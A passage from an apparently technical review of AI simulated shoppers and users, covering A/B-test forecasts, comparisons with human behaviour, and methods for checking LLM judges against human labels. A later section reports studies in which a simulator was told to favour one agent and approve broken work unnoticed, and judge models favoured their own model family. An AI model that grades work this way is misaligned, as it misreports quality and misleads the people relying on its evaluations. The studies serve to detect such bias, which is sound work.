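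Checking an agent's complaints against the session log works best for catching problems the agent invented. A complaint about a login check or a missed click can pass because the event did happen in the session, so a person still has to try the steps that stopped the agent. Touir and colleagues used prototypes that behaved the same way every time, and they list sites that require a login as a limitation.

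## Predicting A/B test results with simulated shoppers

An agent's complaint about a page can be valid even if fixing the problem would not change sales. A/B tests measure the effect on sales directly, and several companies have tried to predict test results with simulated shoppers.

Predicting A/B test results is the hardest useful test of a simulated user, because its predictions are compared with what real customers did rather than with opinions of the design. The effects are also small, often too small to detect without weeks of traffic. An agent that browses just like a customer is still useless for this purpose if it doesn't respond to the difference between the two versions of the page.

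Most studies report **directional agreement**, the share of tests in which the simulated effect and the real effect have the same sign:

directional agreement = tests with matching signs / all tests

Suppose 9.5% of the sock shop's visitors put something in their cart on the old page and 10.2% on the new one, while the figures for simulated shoppers are 20% and 29%. Both changes are positive, so the forecast counts as correct, though the simulated gain of 9 points is about 13 times the real gain of 0.7 points.

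### PAARS, AgentA/B and SimAB

An early attempt at Amazon produced overestimates of this size. In *PAARS*, Mansour, Perelli and colleagues (2025) had a model read customers' anonymized shopping histories and infer a persona from each, including income range and price sensitivity. Agents with these personas then searched and shopped in a text-only store. When the agents guessed which of four products their customer had bought, the personas raised their accuracy from 25% (chance) to 47%. The researchers argue that a forecast doesn't need every agent to match its customer, as long as the group behaves like the real group.

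The researchers simulated three past A/B tests and got the direction right in two. Coin tosses would do at least that well half the time. The simulated changes in sales were also 10 to 30 times too large, and the researchers suspect the instructions pushed the agents toward buying.

In *AGENT A/B*, Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used the UXAgent system to send 1,000 agents to the live Amazon site while a test with 2 million customers was running. The new design hid search filters that had little to do with the customer's query. Of the 500 agents on each version, 403 bought something with the full list of filters and 414 with the shorter one. The researchers report that the human test had a result in the same direction, but give no figures for customers who saw the new design.

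They also report that the agents' purchases differed significantly, with a chi-square value of 5.51. Recalculating it from the two purchase counts gives about 0.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study shows that this kind of simulation can run on a live site, but provides little evidence about whether its forecasts are right.

Rieder, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested *SimAB*, a system from Adobe and ETH Zurich, on a much larger set of 47 past A/B tests, each with a clear winner. Each agent received a persona and static screenshots of both versions, and chose one or neither. The system kept adding agents until one version had a statistically significant lead, which happened in 45 of the 47 tests.

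| | New version really won | Old version really won |
|---|---|---|
| SimAB chose the new version | 22 | 9 |
| SimAB chose the old version | 6 | 8 |

SimAB correctly predicted the winner in 30 of 45 A/B tests (67%). Always choosing the new version would have been correct in 28 (62%). The old version won the other 17 tests, and SimAB predicted only 8 of those correctly, so following its predictions would have meant adopting about half of the harmful changes.

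A significant lead among agents is also weaker evidence than one among customers, because it shows that the model consistently prefers one version, and adding agents cannot correct a preference that customers don't share. Quick agreement among agents was still a useful sign, with 75% accuracy in tests that needed no more than 70 agents, although the abstract gives 83% for "high-confidence cases".

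### How SimGym builds its shoppers

SimGym is the most thorough attempt so far to forecast such tests with agents that browse. It comes from Shopify, whose platform hosts online shops for merchants. Li, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *SimGym*, used it to forecast what happened when shops changed their theme, meaning the visual design and layout of the whole site. The system builds its personas from each shop's click records in six steps:

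1. **Grouping visits.** A program describes each past visit by its length, searches, products viewed, cart additions and spending. It then sorts the visits into five groups of similar ones.
2. **Finding products.** For each group, GPT-5 lists the kinds of product that visitors looked at or bought.
3. **Setting a goal.** Each agent gets one kind of product to look for. A fixed instruction tells it to compare what is available and add something to the cart only if it clearly suits the buyer and the shop inspires enough confidence.
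4. **Choosing typical buyers.** The program picks the visits closest to the middle of each group and summarizes what those buyers did.
5. **Writing a buyer profile.** GPT-5 scores price sensitivity, how thoroughly the buyer explores, and interest in luxury, performance and ethical production. Buyers who look at expensive products but pay less than half as much count as budget shoppers.
6. **Combining the parts.** The agent's prompt joins the goal from step 3 with a profile from the same group.

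The click records come from different visits than the A/B tests, so the personas can't contain the answer.

The agents then browse the live shop in the usual loop of looking and acting, using both a screenshot and the accessibility tree. They keep a record of everything they saw and did in the session. In one example, an agent with expensive tastes looked for a collectible figure in a shop for 3D-printed toys. It skipped several collections of cheap figures and added a $33.18 "Premium Crystal Wing Dragon" to its cart, partly because the shop presented it as a premium edition.

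### Results from 50 shops

Li and colleagues ran 600 agents in each of 50 shops and repeated each simulation. They compared the change in the agents' add-to-cart rate with the change among real visitors. The table also includes versions of the system with parts removed. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Directional agreement | Correlation of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, Gemini 3 Flash | 77% (66–87) | 0.55 (0.32–0.72) |
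| Without screenshots | 70% (58–82) | 0.49 (0.25–0.68) |
| Without screenshots, GPT-OSS | 59% (47–71) | 0.41 (0.15–0.62) |
| Without buyer profiles | 44% (32–56) | 0.02 (−0.26–0.30) |
| Product to look for only | 51% (38–64) | −0.14 (−0.41–0.14) |
| Without memory | 42% (30–54) | 0.00 (−0.28–0.28) |

The difference between 77% and 70%, which Li and colleagues present as evidence that screenshots help, amounts to 3.5 shops out of 50, and the text-only result lies well within the full system's interval. A benefit from screenshots is still plausible, since the themes differed mainly in how they looked. Both versions ran on the same shops, so a shop-by-shop comparison could have detected a smaller benefit, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

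The drops without profiles or memory are too large to be due to chance. Removing memory caused a drop because agents without it often got stuck in loops, and an agent that never reaches a product can't react to how the shop presents it.

The profile result is harder to interpret. The fixed instruction is to buy only what suits the agent's buyer profile, so removing the profile leaves the instruction referring to something missing, which may cause part of the drop. The experiment also doesn't show that the profiles have to come from the shop's own visitors, because it didn't test profiles from elsewhere.

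In an earlier study, *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) tested text-only agents on 20 shops, using either each shop's own profiles or profiles from similar shops. The agents reached 69% agreement when using the shop's own profiles and 62% when using those from similar shops, a difference of between one and two shops. The shop's own profiles predicted the size of the changes much better, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.27. The study compared visitors before and after a theme change, not randomly divided groups, so other events could have affected the results, although the researchers tried to exclude them.

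Another Amazon study suggests that public data can be good enough. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had personas rate screenshots from 40 past tests, half measured by clicks and half by subscriptions.

| Source of personas | Clicks | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own customers | 75% | 80% |
| Public purchase histories | 70% | 90% |
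| Film ratings | 65% | 60% |
| No persona | 45% | 65% |

Each column covers only 20 tests, so a single test changes the result by five percentage points, and only the largest differences are meaningful. These agents saw both versions side by side, unlike customers in an A/B test, who see only one. When the agents saw one version at a time, their accuracy fell to between 40% and 45%. SimGym's result is more impressive because its agents don't see the versions side by side.

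The 77% may be slightly too high even for the same 50 shops. When Li and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of agents from one completed run, agreement leveled off at about 73%. In some shops, the simulated change is probably so close to zero that a different sample reverses its sign.

### What a simple guess would score

A forecaster could skip the agents and always predict the more common direction. If 70% of the new themes raised the add-to-cart rate, always guessing "up" would score 70%, which is within SimGym's interval. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 themes raised the rate, so nobody outside Shopify can compare SimGym with this baseline.

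The correlation of 0.55 is evidence that SimGym does more than guess. Predicting the same change for every shop would produce no correlation with the real results, even if most shops changed in that direction. However, a few shops with very large changes could account for much of the correlation.

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) shows how much the comparison matters. Hut and Masoero simulated 67 past Amazon tests of marketing designs, using 1,000 agents per test, each modeled on a customer who had taken part.

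| Forecast | Directional agreement |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% |
| Always "positive" | 57% |
| A second run of the same live test (estimated) | 69% |
| Simulation | 70% |

The simulation seems to do as well as repeating the live test, but it tended to predict positive effects and most of the real effects were positive, so it would have matched many of them even if its predictions ignored the particular designs. The real results were also noisy. If two live runs of the same test would agree on the direction of the effect only 69% of the time, some of the measured directions are wrong, and a forecast can be counted as correct for matching one of them.

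Hut and Masoero conclude that their result does not clearly show that the simulation can predict direction. In an earlier version of *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, they wrote that it "captures directional signal", although the 70% was the same in both versions.

### Which shops and visitors the result covers

Li and colleagues chose shops with plenty of traffic and clearly different themes, and left out those where a sale, a price change or new products could have affected the result. These choices help isolate the effect of the theme, but they also make the forecasts easier than many that merchants would want. The study provides little evidence about small shops, which have the most to gain from a simulation because they may never get enough visitors for a live test. It also doesn't cover minor changes.

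The 77% also applies to only one of the five groups of visitors, which Li and colleagues call "skimmers" and which made up 26.4% of all visits. Another 59.1% of visits ended almost immediately, and the researchers excluded these because such visitors hardly interact with the design. If a new theme drove more people away at once, this measure would miss it. Changes among skimmers had a correlation of 0.75 with changes across all visits, so they are an imperfect guide to the overall effect. The measure also counts items added to a cart, which do not all become sales.

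All the researchers work for Shopify, which would benefit from a tool that lets merchants test designs quickly. They chose the shops, the group of visitors and the measure, and the data are not public. This doesn't make the figure wrong, and company researchers do sometimes publish unflattering results, as Amazon's did about their own simulator in the comparison above. But outsiders can't check whether another reasonable choice of shops or visitors would have given 65%. Shopify could remove much of this doubt by publishing its forecasts before the live tests begin and the results for every shop afterwards.

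### Screening 20 designs

Suppose a merchant has 20 new designs and uses SimGym to predict whether each would do better than the current page. At 77% accuracy, the expected number of wrong predictions is

20 × (1 − 0.77) = 4.6

The number of errors could easily range from two to eight by chance alone. The accuracy is also uncertain, and the expected number of errors would be 2.6 or 6.8 at the ends of its confidence interval.

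The merchant also needs to know which predictions are wrong. Suppose six designs are really better than the current page and 14 are worse, and that the simulation is equally accurate for both kinds. On average, the results would be:

| | Really better | Really worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicts better | 4.6 | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Simulation predicts worse | 1.4 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

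If the merchant launched all of the roughly eight recommended designs without live tests, about three would do harm. If the merchant tested only those eight live, the simulation would save 12 live tests but miss one or two good designs. That could be worthwhile for a shop with enough traffic for only a few tests a year.

Screening would help less with a simulation that favors new designs. SimAB picked 79% of the new versions that won, but also 53% of those that lost. At these rates, about 12 of the 20 designs would pass, and only 39% of those would really be better, compared with 30% if they were chosen at random.

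The example also optimistically assumes that the 20 predictions are independent. Li and colleagues tested one change in each of 50 shops, while this merchant is testing 20 designs in one shop. If the agents favor large product photos more than the shop's customers do, they will overrate every design that has them. The designs may also differ only slightly. In Benomar and colleagues' tests on public ratings of books, jokes and films, forecasts were least accurate when the real difference was small.

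### When a live test is still needed

A merchant still needs a live test when a mistake would be serious or when the decision depends on the size of the gain. A $20,000 redesign, for example, has to raise sales enough to justify its price, and simulations are poor at predicting how much sales will change. In Hut and Masoero's tests, the average error was several times the typical real effect. Dividing every forecast by a fixed number would not fix this, because some simulations underestimate the effect. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found that a model's raw predictions for news headlines recovered only 39% of the real effect.

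Directional agreement also has no category for "no real difference", a common result. When Hut and Masoero classified tests as harmful, inconclusive or worth launching, the simulation's category matched the live test's in 41% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing.

A company also has reason to run a live test when a change is unlike any it has tried. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* points out that a live test is valid because it assigns visitors at random, while a simulation is valid only if the model's responses to the change track people's responses. A company can check this on past tests, but not for a new kind of change. A merchant who has tested dozens of banners has some basis for trusting a forecast about another banner, but much less for trusting one about a first subscription plan.

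Simulations can also support a live test instead of replacing it. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) discusses methods that use a model's predictions to reduce the number of people a test needs. The final estimate still depends on real customers, so poor predictions would lead to a smaller reduction but wouldn't determine the result.

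## How simulated users behave differently from people

Simulated shoppers can predict whether sales will rise or fall without acting much like any real customer, because errors about individuals may cancel out in the total. This doesn't help in a usability test, because the team wants to see where people hesitate, misread a label or give up, and a simulated user that behaves differently will run into different problems.

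The two broadest comparisons of simulated and human users, one covering 31 models and the other four countries, both use text conversations, so they are only indirect evidence about how simulated users behave on screens. The direct comparisons on screens are newer and cover fewer models.

### Conversations with a service assistant

Both studies use τ-bench, a test for customer-service assistants. The customer receives a written goal, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle, and chats with an assistant that can look up and change records. A program then checks whether the records are correct. A language model normally plays the customer, but in these studies people played that role while the assistant stayed the same.

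*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models on 165 airline and retail tasks. The models were more polite, uniform and cooperative than the people. The table shows GPT-4o's messages as an example.

| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
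| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Changing approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated users gave more information than people did at the start. A person asking for help with a return might mention only a first name, while a simulated user might add an email address, order number and purchase date. When something went wrong, simulated users were less likely than people to complain and more likely to try another approach.

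This makes the assistant's job easier. If a simulated customer gives the order number unprompted, the assistant isn't tested on whether it would have asked for it. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers, but did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, completing up to 77.8%.

To compare simulators, the researchers average six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover behavior in the conversation, one covers the assistant's success rate and one covers the customer's ratings. For each feature of behavior, with *M* as the model's figure and *H* as people's, the score is

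100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside the GPT series, more capable models did not reliably behave more like people.

The models also often gave higher ratings than people did. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant 1.11 points higher than people did for how human it seemed and 0.83 points higher for whether they would use it again, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

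In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same assistant on retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. The assistant completed 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A team that switched simulators between tests of two versions of its assistant could mistake a difference like this for an improvement in the assistant.

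They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the assistant succeeded in five simulated runs (0%, 20% and so on up to 100%). The calibration error is the average gap between simulated and human success rates across these levels, weighted by the number of human attempts:

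calibration error = Σ *w* × |human success − simulated success|

The table covers participants aged 18 to 34. African American Vernacular English is a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

| Participants | Calibration error, in points | Assistant's success |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
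| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Simulated success averages 50% by design, because the six levels are evenly spaced. Speakers of Standard American English of all ages averaged almost the same, 50.6%, because overestimates on some tasks canceled out underestimates on others, but the calibration error was still 11.7 points. Speakers of African American Vernacular English averaged 39.4%, with an error of 20.3 points. The difference in success remained when the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. But they recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so the cause may not be dialect alone.

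Some calibration error would appear even if people and models behaved identically. The assistant was just unlucky on some of the tasks it failed five times in a row, and it would do better on those in any rerun. This can't explain the differences between groups, though, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated figures.

The conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. In the conversations with people, the customer usually caused the failure, for example through a misunderstanding. A team that tested only with simulators would therefore miss much of its customers' confusion.

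### First clicks and longer paths

A first-click test shows people a picture of a page, gives them a task and records where they click first. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used 12 such tests from real design projects, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. GPT-4.1 predicted how many participants would click each area, given the screenshot, a list of clickable areas and a description of the participants.

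The model's most popular area matched people's in 71% of tasks, but the distribution of clicks differed significantly in 53%. People clicked an average of 9.0 different areas per task, while the model predicted 5.4. The model usually gave nearly all the clicks to one area whose label was related to the task, and often left out people's second or third choice.

Suppose 60 of 100 customers look for the sock shop's delivery prices under "Delivery" and 25 click a banner that isn't a link. If a model puts 95 clicks on "Delivery", it identifies the most popular choice, but its results hide how many customers the banner misleads. In the real tests, some people clicked banners, confused similar labels or turned to the contact page when they couldn't find an answer, and the model reproduced little of this behavior.

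Using a newer model, GPT-5.2, did not meaningfully improve the results, with or without reasoning. Neither did using individual personas or changing the randomness of the output. All three researchers work for the research arm of UXtweak, a user-research platform that could lose business if models replaced participants. Their commercial interest is the opposite of that of companies that build simulated shoppers.

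For longer tasks, researchers can compare an agent's actions with recordings of people. In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 the screens that people had seen during 100 desktop tasks and had it choose each next action. It chose exactly the same action as the person in 52.2% of cases as an ordinary agent, and in 53.7% when told to act like a user. Their own system, also called COGENT, reached 59.8%. It uses separate steps for what the user notices, remembers and understands, and for how the user feels about their progress.

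No simulator should be expected to reach 100%, since two people often take different routes. On another 43 tasks, Chi and colleagues therefore divided the difference between agents and people by the difference among people:

gap = distance between agent and people / distance between people

The distance is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into another, adjusted for length. A gap of 1 would mean an agent differs from people as much as people differ from each other. The average gap was about 2 for every agent, and COGENT's 2.0 was not significantly better than the others. When the agent told to act like a user was given about as many model calls as COGENT, it matched people's sequences about as well, so some of COGENT's advantage may come from extra computation.

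### When shoppers leave without buying

Online shoppers can leave without finishing, an option these desktop tasks lack. For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded 692 sessions by 51 people doing their own shopping on Amazon over four weeks. Four models then predicted 902 actions from 90 of the sessions. The models received the shopper's earlier actions, a profile based on a survey and interview, and the page's code, but no screenshots.

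In 40 sessions, people left without trying to buy anything. The last column of the table is calculated from how many of these exits each model missed.

| Model | Exact next action | Exits predicted | Exits predicted at the right moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 29 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8% | 5 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 8.3% | 0 | 0 |

Exact-match scoring is strict for searches because a predicted search must use the same words as the real one. But the models almost never predicted an exit correctly, even though an exit has no wording to match. These are older models, and current ones may do better, but a shop should not assume that a simulated customer will leave when a real one would.

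GPT-4.1 scored 22.1% at predicting exact actions without the profiles, slightly higher than with them. SimGym's forecasts of group behavior, however, lost their accuracy without buyer profiles. Profiles may therefore help predict how a group responds even when they don't help predict one person's next click.

### Falling for deceptive designs

Agents appear to behave much more like people in a test of designs that trick users. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted nine kinds of deceptive design into 55 live websites and created 313 tasks in which users would encounter them. Twenty-nine people and five agents took part. Most of the people believed the tricks came from the websites themselves.

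The table shows how often people and three of the agents avoided some of these tricks. Browser Use is an open-source agent that receives screenshots and page code, while Anthropic's agent receives only screenshots.

| Design | People | Browser Use, GPT-5 | Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fee or other information | 17.6% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 9.4% |
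| Preselected extra | 44.1% | 36.7% | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Confusing wording | 46.7% | 42.9% | 51.2% | 34.1% |
| Disguised advertisement | 60.0% | 69.0% | 45.2% | 83.9% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 65.5% |
| All nine designs | 67.5% | 68.3% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

The designs that most often caught people also tended to catch agents. No difference between people and an agent on a single design was statistically significant, but each figure comes from only about 30 to 45 attempts, so a gap as large as the one for preselected extras (44% to 13%) could well be real.

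Similar rates can also have different causes. Participants said they often closed pop-ups by reflex without reading them. Browser Use could find a faint close button in the page code, but when it marked a disguised advertisement, it sometimes cut off the small label identifying the ad. Clearer wording might therefore help an agent that reads the text but not a customer who ignores it. The participants' median age was 25, and older shoppers may be easier to deceive.

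### Likely causes

None of these studies isolates a cause, but training is the most obvious candidate. Developers train chat models to be helpful and computer-use agents to complete tasks. Models trained this way will tend to volunteer information, forgive mistakes and keep shopping, which is consistent with simulated users' extra politeness and their failure to leave when people would. *SusBench* complicates this explanation, because agents trained to complete tasks still fell for many of the tricks that caught people.

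Models also tend to behave like an average person. GPT-4.1 concentrated its clicks, much as other models kept their chart ratings within narrow ranges. Personas made little difference in the first-click study, even though they included participants' age, education, personality and relevant experience. Such a profile doesn't show how a person behaves on a confusing page.

Agents don't get tired either. They can read the screen as closely at step 40 as at step 1. Telling a model to be frustrated may change its comments without changing its actions, so COGENT stores frustration as a value that can affect the next decision. In a demonstration with only one pair of runs, an agent with high initial frustration asked for help after one failed attempt, while one with low frustration tried again. In a comparison with 42 people, those under more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard,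 but the agent showed no significant link between time pressure and switching.

Finally, a simulated customer has nothing at stake. This may help explain the Amazon results, where people were spending their own money, but it can't explain the differences in the conversation studies, because the human participants were also only playing customers.

Better instructions may not correct all of these differences. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features of the model's behavior moved closer to people's, but the model's overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

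### Testing the simulators

Checking whether a simulator follows its instructions is easier than checking whether it resembles people. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven simulators on 375 customer-service tasks, all with GPT-5.5 as the assistant. A model wrote several criteria for each task, such as not giving a phone number before the assistant asks for it. A simulator's fidelity score is the share of its conversations in which it meets every criterion.

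The assistant's average success rate varied from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator. In 24.4% of the conversations where the assistant succeeded, the simulator had broken its instructions. On telecom tasks, the assistant succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but Sonnet's fidelity score was 47% and GPT-4.1-mini's was 74%.

The simulator's most common fault was giving information too early. This lowered the assistant's success rate by only about four points on average, so a team that looks only at success will rarely notice it. It also led the assistant to make about one fewer tool call in successful conversations, because the simulator had done part of the assistant's work. Abandoning or changing the customer's goal was rarer and lowered success by about 52 points.

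A real customer who gave a phone number too early would fail the fidelity test, so a high score does not mean that a simulator is realistic. The model that grades the conversations also misses faults. In 54 telecom conversations, the simulator skipped an action it was supposed to take, such as changing a phone setting, but the model passed 23 of these on every criterion. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar grader to check whether a simulated user who sends images behaves coherently.

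In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (November 2026) tested existing evaluation suites for user simulators. They had a simulator replay real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on websites, games and other projects. They then planted ten faults, one at a time, and checked whether the suites gave the faulty replays lower scores.

| Evaluation suite | Faults detected, out of 10 | Detected favoritism toward one agent |
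|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 6 | No |
| VISTA | 5 | No |
| SWE-Together | 6 | No |
| The researchers' own | 10 | Yes |

The researchers created the favoritism by telling the simulator to excuse one agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three existing suites detected it. The suites' combined scores were even higher for simulators that had been told to approve broken work. Undetected favoritism matters for any team that compares products with simulated users, especially since models used as judges can favor models from their own family.

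The researchers' own suite got a perfect score, but this is less impressive than it looks because they designed both the faults and the suite, and because a fault counts as detected if any one of a suite's measures falls reliably. The measure that detected the favoritism compares the simulator's ranking of agents with a ranking based on real users. It separated biased from unbiased sets of conversations almost perfectly when all the sampled conversations were biased, but did little better than chance when only a tenth were.

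A simulator can also approve bad work when no one has planted a fault in it. In two replays of the same session with different agents, the simulated user asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and banner. It called the result "perfect" both times, although one agent delivered the image files and the other delivered only instructions for generating them. A design team can run a similar check by giving its simulated shopper a page with a "Pay" button that doesn't work and seeing whether it reports the problem.

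### Can simulated users replace participants?

Opponents of replacing human participants with models argue that models understate the differences between people and can't report experiences they have never had. The first-click study gives the strongest evidence for this from on-screen tasks. When asked to explain their clicks, people mentioned earlier visits to similar sites, options they had considered and conditions that made the text hard to process. GPT-4.1 mostly made general remarks about the page, and it also invented complaints about small text. Its most common answer matched people's on only half of the multiple-choice questions.

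Models can also misrepresent groups of people. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, using a single default simulator would have hidden the gap in success between speakers of the two American dialects. Telling the model to imitate each group might reveal the gap, but it might also produce stereotypes, a risk that worried the researchers who tried UXAgent.

Supporters see simulated users as a way to pilot studies, rank products and repeat tests cheaply. UXAgent's reviewers found it useful for improving a study plan before recruiting anyone. Guo and colleagues add an ethical reason: manipulative designs can harm the people who test them, so agents could test such designs first. They still want researchers to check the results against human data.

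The evidence on ranking is encouraging but limited. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had six simulators rank nine agents and compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Nine agents form 36 pairs. The best simulator on this measure scored 0.67, which means that 30 pairs were in the right order and six were in the wrong order. The simulator with the best overall score in the study scored only 0.44 here, with 26 pairs in the right order. The same AI judge interpreted the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any bias it has could make the rankings look more alike than they are.

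Kuric and colleagues tested two models from one company and trained neither on human data. This is too little evidence for their conclusion that models that fail to predict first clicks can't be relied on to predict more complex behavior. PerceptUI improved considerably when trained on human data, and SimGym's forecasts were somewhat informative about groups of shoppers. But neither result shows that a model can predict how many customers will misread a label, or which ones.

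A sock shop can reasonably use simulated customers to find a broken form or a gap in its test plan, because its staff can confirm those findings themselves. To rank several designs, it could follow the approach Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend for comparing assistants. The team runs the broad comparison with simulators, has people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reports whether the ranking stays the same.

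## Checking a judge against people and correcting its numbers

A team can estimate how often a judge will be wrong on the team's own pages by having people label a sample of them. A published agreement rate doesn't show this. The team can also use the labels to correct the overall success rate the judge reports.

### The procedure

1. **State the decision.** Choosing between two checkout pages requires different evidence from publishing the share of purchases that succeed.
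2. **Set a threshold.** Before anyone sees results, the team writes down which errors matter and how many it can accept. For example, the judge may pass at most 10% of broken checkouts.
3. **Draw a sample.** The team picks runs at random from every agent, page or design it wants to compare. If it deliberately includes extra runs of one kind, it has to weight them down in the totals.
4. **Label it.** At least two people label every run separately, without seeing the judge's verdict.
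5. **Measure human agreement.** If people disagree often, the team clarifies the instructions and starts again, or accepts that the question is a matter of taste.
6. **Count the judge's errors.** The team counts wrong passes and wrong failures separately, for each system in the comparison.
7. **Repeat the check after changes.** If only the judge changes, the team can run the new one on the runs that people have already labeled. If the agent or website changes, some new labels are necessary, because the judge may make different mistakes on the new runs.

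Step 4 matters because a judge's reasoning can change people's minds. This happened to the annotators who reread their verdicts alongside the Universal Verifier's. Rosset and colleagues treat that verifier as one more annotator and compare how well it agrees with people to how well people agree with each other.

For the threshold in step 2, the number of failures in the sample matters more than its total size. A judge that correctly fails 10 out of 10 broken checkouts could still pass a quarter of broken checkouts in the long run. The judge would have to correctly fail about 30 out of 30 for us to be reasonably sure that its wrong-pass rate is below 10%.

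### Four judges on the same 100 runs

Ma and colleagues followed most of these steps for their benchmark of assistants that work with pictures and software tools. Three experts separately labeled the same 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent setups, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Pairs of experts agreed on 89% of runs on average, with a kappa of 0.78. At least two of the three experts passed 44 of the runs. The table compares four judges with the experts' majority verdicts. Some of its counts are calculated from the published error rates.

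| Judge | Wrong passes | Wrong failures | Agreement | Judged success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2 | 12 | 86% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 3 | 87% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 84% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 18 | 80% | 28% |

Switching the judge from GPT-5.4 to Qwen would raise the success rate from 28% to 51% on the same runs. Gemini misjudged 16 runs, but its success rate is closest to the 44% from human judges because its wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancel out. Qwen has the highest agreement with people but passed five times as many failed runs as Claude. Ma and colleagues chose Claude because they preferred to underestimate the agents.

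Claude, Gemini and Qwen also judged the full set of runs, and the ranking of the agents hardly changed. A strict or lenient judge can leave the ranking unchanged if it is equally strict with every agent. Qwen, however, was more lenient with agents from its own family, scoring them 6.8 percentage points higher than Gemini did, compared with 1.3 points higher for other agents.

The sample covers only five of the benchmark's 14 model settings, and 20 runs per setting are too few to show whether the judge favors one of them. The experts received exactly the same information as the judge, which makes the comparison fair, but it can't reveal mistakes that both made because evidence was missing. For example, they could both miss that an order never reached the shop's database.

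A second judge in the study checked whether the simulated user had behaved sensibly. It agreed with a human labeler on 77% of the runs, less than the 90% it would have reached by passing every run. The labeler marked only 10 runs as failures, and the judge caught four of them.

### Errors that cancel out

In *StructAgent*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of a judge for web tasks with human labels on 150 runs. The judge follows WebJudge's method and runs on Qwen3.5-27B.

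| | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and people agree | 129 | 86.0% |
| Judge passes, people fail | 7 | 4.7% |
| Judge fails, people pass | 14 | 9.3% |

The judge was wrong on 21 runs, or 14%. Seven of these were wrong passes, which offset half of the 14 wrong failures, so the success rate based on the judge's verdicts was only 4.7 points below the rate based on people's.

How far the errors cancel depends on how many runs really succeed. Suppose people had passed 75 of the 150 runs. The judge would then have recognized 61 of 75 successes (81%) and 68 of 75 failures (91%). At those rates, it would underrate an agent that completes 90% of its tasks, giving it a score of 74%, and overrate one that completes 10%, giving it 17%.

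The figure of 75 is an assumption, because Wu and colleagues report the errors as shares of all 150 runs and don't say how many runs people passed. The judge would have missed 28% of the successes if people had passed 50 runs, and 14% if they had passed 100. Because the published 4.7% is a share of all runs, it is not a false positive rate, and a reader can't use it to correct the agents' scores.

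Among agents built on Qwen3.5-27B, Wu and colleagues' own scored 52.3% and the best competitor scored 51.7%. This 0.6-point lead is weak evidence that their agent is better, because the judge is wrong on 14% of runs and may not make the same errors for both agents.

### Correcting the success rate

A correction needs two figures from the human labels. **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of true successes that the judge passes. **Specificity** is the share of true failures that the judge fails, or 1 minus the false positive rate.

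The judge's passes consist of the successes it recognizes and the failures it wrongly accepts:

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

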